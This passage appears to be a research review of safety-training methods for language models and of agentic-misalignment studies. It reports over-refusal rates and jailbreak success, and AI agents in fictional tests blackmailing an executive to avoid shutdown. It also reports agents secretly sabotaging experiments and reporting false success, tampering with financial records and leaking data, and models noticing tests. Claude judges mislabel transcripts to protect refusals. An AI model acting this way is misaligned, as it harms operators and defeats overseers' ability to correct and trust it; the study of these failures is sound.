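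|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, with retries | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| Single-attempt refusals and the model's own harmless answers | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals, external harmless answers and pairs | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Most of the improvement in general safety disappeared along with the over-refusal. The untrained model gave unsafe answers 26.3% of the time, and political training with harmless data lowered that by only 6 or 7 points. The near-perfect rate of 0.2% probably came from refusing anything that sounded risky, and readers shown only the rate of harmful answers would have mistaken it for excellent generalisation.

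All of this concerns one topic and mostly one model. Where to draw the line between persuasion and information is also a policy choice, and another developer might draw it elsewhere.

### A safer copy scores each word

The training answers in ThinkSafe are on-policy only at the start. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this causes part of the remaining damage. Their method, OPSA, has the target answer each prompt afresh during training, without any special instruction. A frozen copy that does have the instruction then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for every next token. The basic loss is

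$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $c$ is the instruction that only the copy receives. For harmful prompts it demands a refusal, and for harmless ones it demands a helpful answer. The main experiments average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction.

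A harmful answer written by the target serves as a kind of negative example, which the instructed copy corrects token by token. Suppose that, when asked for the forged doctor's note, the target starts with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 25%, while the copy would start with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 94%. A step of size 1 on this loss changes each logit by the copy's probability minus the target's, so the logit for "Sure" falls by 0.65 and the logit for "Sorry" rises by 0.69. If both models give an outlandish opening a probability of one in a thousand, its logit doesn't change. The loss can't greatly lower the logits of tokens the target was already unlikely to produce, which removes the main cause of the squeezing effect.

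The copy is useful only if the instruction makes it safer. Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, which they call the teacher flip rate, and chose the instruction with the highest rate. That rate was 77.5% for Qwen3 0.6B and 54.25% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model.

The researchers compared OPSA with SafeChain's original answers and with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe. Each table cell gives the results before training and after training with SafeChain, ThinkSafe and OPSA, in that order. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak.

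| Model | HarmBench: harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reasoning and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 / 56.6 / 7.6 / 4.4 | 0.2 / 3.0 / 24.4 / 7.6 | 51.7 / 39.1 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.0 / 52.4 / 8.8 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 7.6 / 20.8 | 71.4 / 66.3 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.7 / 49.1 / 0.8 / 1.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 14.9 / 11.3 | 84.0 / 84.3 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
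| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 88.2 / 62.7 / 39.9 / 25.0 | 0.5 / 3.0 / 27.0 / 8.7 | 61.2 / 59.8 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 70.8 / 52.6 / 8.4 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 1.6 / 14.6 / 8.1 | 73.0 / 69.5 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

These figures only partly support the idea that training on a model's own answers preserves its abilities. On average, the models lost 4.5 points with SafeChain's answers, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. Replacing SafeChain's answers with the model's own, as ThinkSafe does, therefore reduced the average loss by about one point, and ThinkSafe did worse than SafeChain on two of the five models. Even with OPSA, the smallest Qwen3 lost 3.7 points.

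ThinkSafe had better results in the original study, perhaps because Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, while Fu and colleagues updated every weight. The two studies also used different reasoning tests.

It's also unclear how much of OPSA's advantage comes from fresh samples, because OPSA also learns from the copy's full set of probabilities at each position, while ThinkSafe learns only from the token that was written. Lee and colleagues tested a version of ThinkSafe on Qwen3 0.6B that kept the fixed answers but, on harmless prompts, trained the model to match the original model's full probabilities. This raised ThinkSafe's reasoning score from 44.0 to 45.5, almost level with on-policy self-distillation at 45.7, and the average failure rate was lower (26.4% against 28.9%). It took about three and a half hours, compared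 with 37 hours for the on-policy method.

### Over-refusal that XSTest misses

Neither method solved over-refusal. After training, no model refused more than 5.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, but ThinkSafe's models refused 8–27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and OPSA's refused 8–21%. Before training, the models refused at most 0.5% of these prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* had already shown that XSTest misses this kind of over-refusal. ThinkSafe's low XSTest figures therefore don't prove that self-written answers avoid it.

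A stronger instruction seems to increase over-refusal. Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate, but their detailed results for smaller training sets contradict this. Qwen3 1.7B refused almost none of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts with the weakest of three instructions, but 19% with the strongest.

OPSA was most effective against prefilling attacks, none of which succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models. These attacks exploit the opening of an answer, and the copy differed from the target mostly in the first ten or so tokens, so OPSA made most of its corrections there. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3 8B only 0.7% of the time after OPSA, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests.

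### Training on fewer tokens

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the longer the target's unsafe answer is, the less often the instructed copy can steer it back to safety. About 8% of tokens carried 80% of the training signal, and roughly half of the signal in those tokens reflected differences unrelated to safety, such as punctuation and word choice. Their version stops the samples early and trains on about 2% of the tokens. Another variant, *PolicyAlign* (2026), gives the copy a written policy to follow.

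Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict the training even more. Their safer copy has no instruction. They add a fixed vector to its activations, one that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model, and this makes it refuse nearly everything. Comparing its predictions with the original model's yields a list of 50 tokens that the vector favours most, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The target then answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each, and learns from the copy only through

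$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{v \in S} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v)}$$

where $S$ is the list, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safer copy, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. There are no harmless examples at all.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the average attack success rate over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the general ability score rose from 68.90 to 69.17. The copy refused 95–100% of 805 ordinary requests, including one about cleaning a showerhead, but the trained models refused only 1.2–4.0%, about as many as before. They had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests without also learning to refuse almost everything, as the copy did. However, Li and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

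The method worked less well elsewhere. Llama 3 8B hardly became safer (3.75% to 3.54%). The ability scores above come from models that always chose the most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 60.08 to 55.63, and its mathematics score from 35.4% to 23.8%. Small changes in probability may not alter the most likely token, but they can cause errors in a long calculation when the model samples at random.

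Staying on-policy was not enough to protect the models either. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens, Llama 3.2 3B's average score on mathematics and coding fell from 44.9% to 41.1%, even without random sampling. Choosing the wrong tokens was far worse. In one test they built the token list from the original model's answers instead of the safer copy's, and it filled with line breaks. Attack success against Llama 3 8B on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

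These methods can only bring out refusals the model can already write. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model had the lowest flip rate of the three that Fu and colleagues measured, and it still gave harmful answers to a quarter of HarmBench's requests after OPSA. A model without earlier safety training would probably do worse. Qwen3 8B refuses most ordinary harmful requests when told to, but it needed repeated and firmer instructions before it refused thousands of requests for political persuasion.

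## Training Claude on scenarios built from a known failure

Refusals help only when someone makes a harmful request. An AI agent, which acts through tools such as email, can also do harm that nobody asked for. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of this that used fictional scenarios. In the best-known one, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Many models, including models from other developers, threatened to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

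*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use. Like the malicious replies that He and Glass searched for, the failure was rare in practice but easy to produce with the right prompt.

### Why the older safety data missed it

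Anthropic considered three possible explanations for such behaviour: its safety training accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities caused it as a side effect, or the safety training had a gap. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an agentic test, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would.

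Two results fit this account. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

The evidence that the problem wasn't a side effect of other training is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their models kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training on coding, for example, contributed to the problem.

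### Ten thousand good examples with little effect

The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. The model responded to them, and a judge model removed the transcripts in which it took the unethical option. The first attempt was SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts.

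The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime).

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
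| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprisingly poor, since every training transcript showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. One likely reason is that SFT mostly reinforced what the model already did. If it gave in to temptation about as often in the generated scenarios as in the tests, nearly four in five of its answers would have passed the filter. Selecting answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, perhaps because that model was also unreliable at scoring answers in these situations.

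Kutasov and colleagues got better answers by adding an instruction while sampling and removing it before training, much as ThinkSafe does for refusals. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules, and leave final decisions to humans.

The model resisted the temptation in both sets of answers, because the filter removed any transcript in which it gave in, but the explanations differed. In one answer sampled without the instruction, an AI that inspects ships declined to sabotage a rival, but wrote mostly about the rival's poor safety record. Answers sampled with the instruction dealt more with the model's ethical obligations. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

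Training reduced misbehaviour further when the well-behaved answers came after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve the model's goals. The instruction made the bad action more likely, so training on the good answers presumably had more to correct.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset put the user, instead of the AI, in the difficult position. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up the approval process, and says the decision needs the grid's operators and leadership.

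Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, although the model in them has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's published description of how Claude should think and behave. Another instance, given the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the draft.

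Most of the benefit depended on rewriting the preferred answers. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' prompts raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the drafts and the rewrites, so the difference didn't come from using a more capable model.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large collection of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To avoid teaching the model that Claude misbehaves, the instructions for generating these documents forbade examples of it doing so, which is sensible when a model is trained by imitation.

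### Fixing a test and fixing a behaviour

A model can do better on a test without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor tests the model in a wide range of simulated situations. Training on test-like scenarios made blackmail much rarer but did not improve results on this broader assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

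This result favours training data that is unlike the test, but the two sets of answers were also produced differently. The advice answers went through the constitutional rewrite, while the answers to test-like scenarios were sampled with an instruction. Rewriting both sets in the same way would show how much the choice of scenario mattered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, records only two deceptive actions by Sonnet 4.5 across about 52,000 prompts from the expanded test suite.

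But Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version did so unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspected this was related to the model's safety training, which now covered behaviours similar to some in the tests.

Later work suggests that this awareness affected the blackmail result. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for identifying which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to use later. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the blackmail scenario, these words included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

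Seven percent is still a low rate for this test, so recognising the test probably explains only part of the improvement. The system card supports this, reporting that suppressing signs of test awareness made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some evaluations, but never more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

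Haiku 4.5's result is even harder to interpret. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic declines to publish full results for these tests because the model often recognised them. But Anthropic later included Haiku 4.5 among the models with perfect scores.

Removing the test-like scenarios from training did not stop Claude from mentioning that it might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says that the model never trained on such scenarios and instead learned from users' dilemmas. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final model mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to consider why a user might be asking something also encouraged it to think it was being tested.

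Suppressing that awareness increased Opus 4.5's misbehaviour only slightly, and only in some evaluations. Anthropic concluded that awareness had less influence on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5, although the two experiments weren't directly comparable. It no longer treats these scenarios as its main evidence about agentic misbehaviour. Anthropic found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, so far with only modest effects on its behaviour.

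Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a specific jailbreak, where they consider it sensible to train directly on the problem. Templated attack prompts can be used for this training. By contrast, the researchers see blackmail in a fictional company as a symptom of a broader problem, which may remain even if the model stops blackmailing.

### What became of the negative examples

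In the main experiments, Anthropic used the failures to identify what its safety data lacked, then filtered them out. The drop from 22% to 15% is therefore weak evidence about training on a model's own failures.

A more informative experiment would have used the transcripts Anthropic discarded as rejected answers in DPO, with a well-behaved answer to the same scenario as the preferred one. DPO outperformed SFT in SEAS, which suggests that these failures might have been useful. Training on them might also have taught the model to recognise the tests even more readily.

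Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. But they give no figures for this comparison, so it's impossible to tell whether reinforcement learning's negative gradient added anything.

In another reinforcement learning experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat tasks, most of which contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. The users' messages stayed the same and the tools were useless for the tasks, yet scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved somewhat faster. This supports the idea that the older data was too narrow.

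The account gives no over-refusal rates. Training a model to look for ethical problems and hidden motives could plausibly cause over-refusal, which for an agent could mean abandoning legitimate work because the situation looks suspicious.

### Failures that remained in summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in fictional workplaces. They ran each of three scenarios 20 times per model:

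- **Sabotage.** The agent objects to an experiment on another AI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs, in one case by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. No Claude model did this secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission and told the team in 13 runs.
- **Fraud.** A company founder wants to hide a \$35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1.
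- **Leaks.** The agent believes its company has published a misleading safety result. Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 runs and Opus 4.5 in none. In an earlier run, however, Opus 4.5 gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her write a post to outside researchers.

These rates don't rank the models fairly. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they didn't find a version that made the model fail. They also didn't compare models with and without Anthropic's newer training. The results show that models with perfect blackmail scores can still overstep their authority in other situations.

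In the sabotage and leak scenarios, the agents often acted for ethical reasons. Training that emphasises ethical reasoning might encourage this behaviour, but Lynch and colleagues didn't test that. Gemini also behaved this way, so it can happen without Anthropic's training.

Their fourth case concerns how negative examples are chosen. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The judges had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt also said that transcripts labelled as non-compliant would become negative examples, to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

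Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt instead said that transcripts labelled as compliant would become negative examples, its error rate fell to 3.3%. Several judges wrote in their reasoning that the truthful label would train future models not to refuse. Judges from other developers were wrong only 1–14% of the time, but the transcripts involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

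A judge like this could exclude from the training data the transcripts that developers want to train against. Leaving out the sentence about how the labels would be used reduced Opus 4.8's error rate to 18.9%. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the Claude judges' error rates to 7–23% even with that sentence included. However, several of them then often declined to give a label. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.
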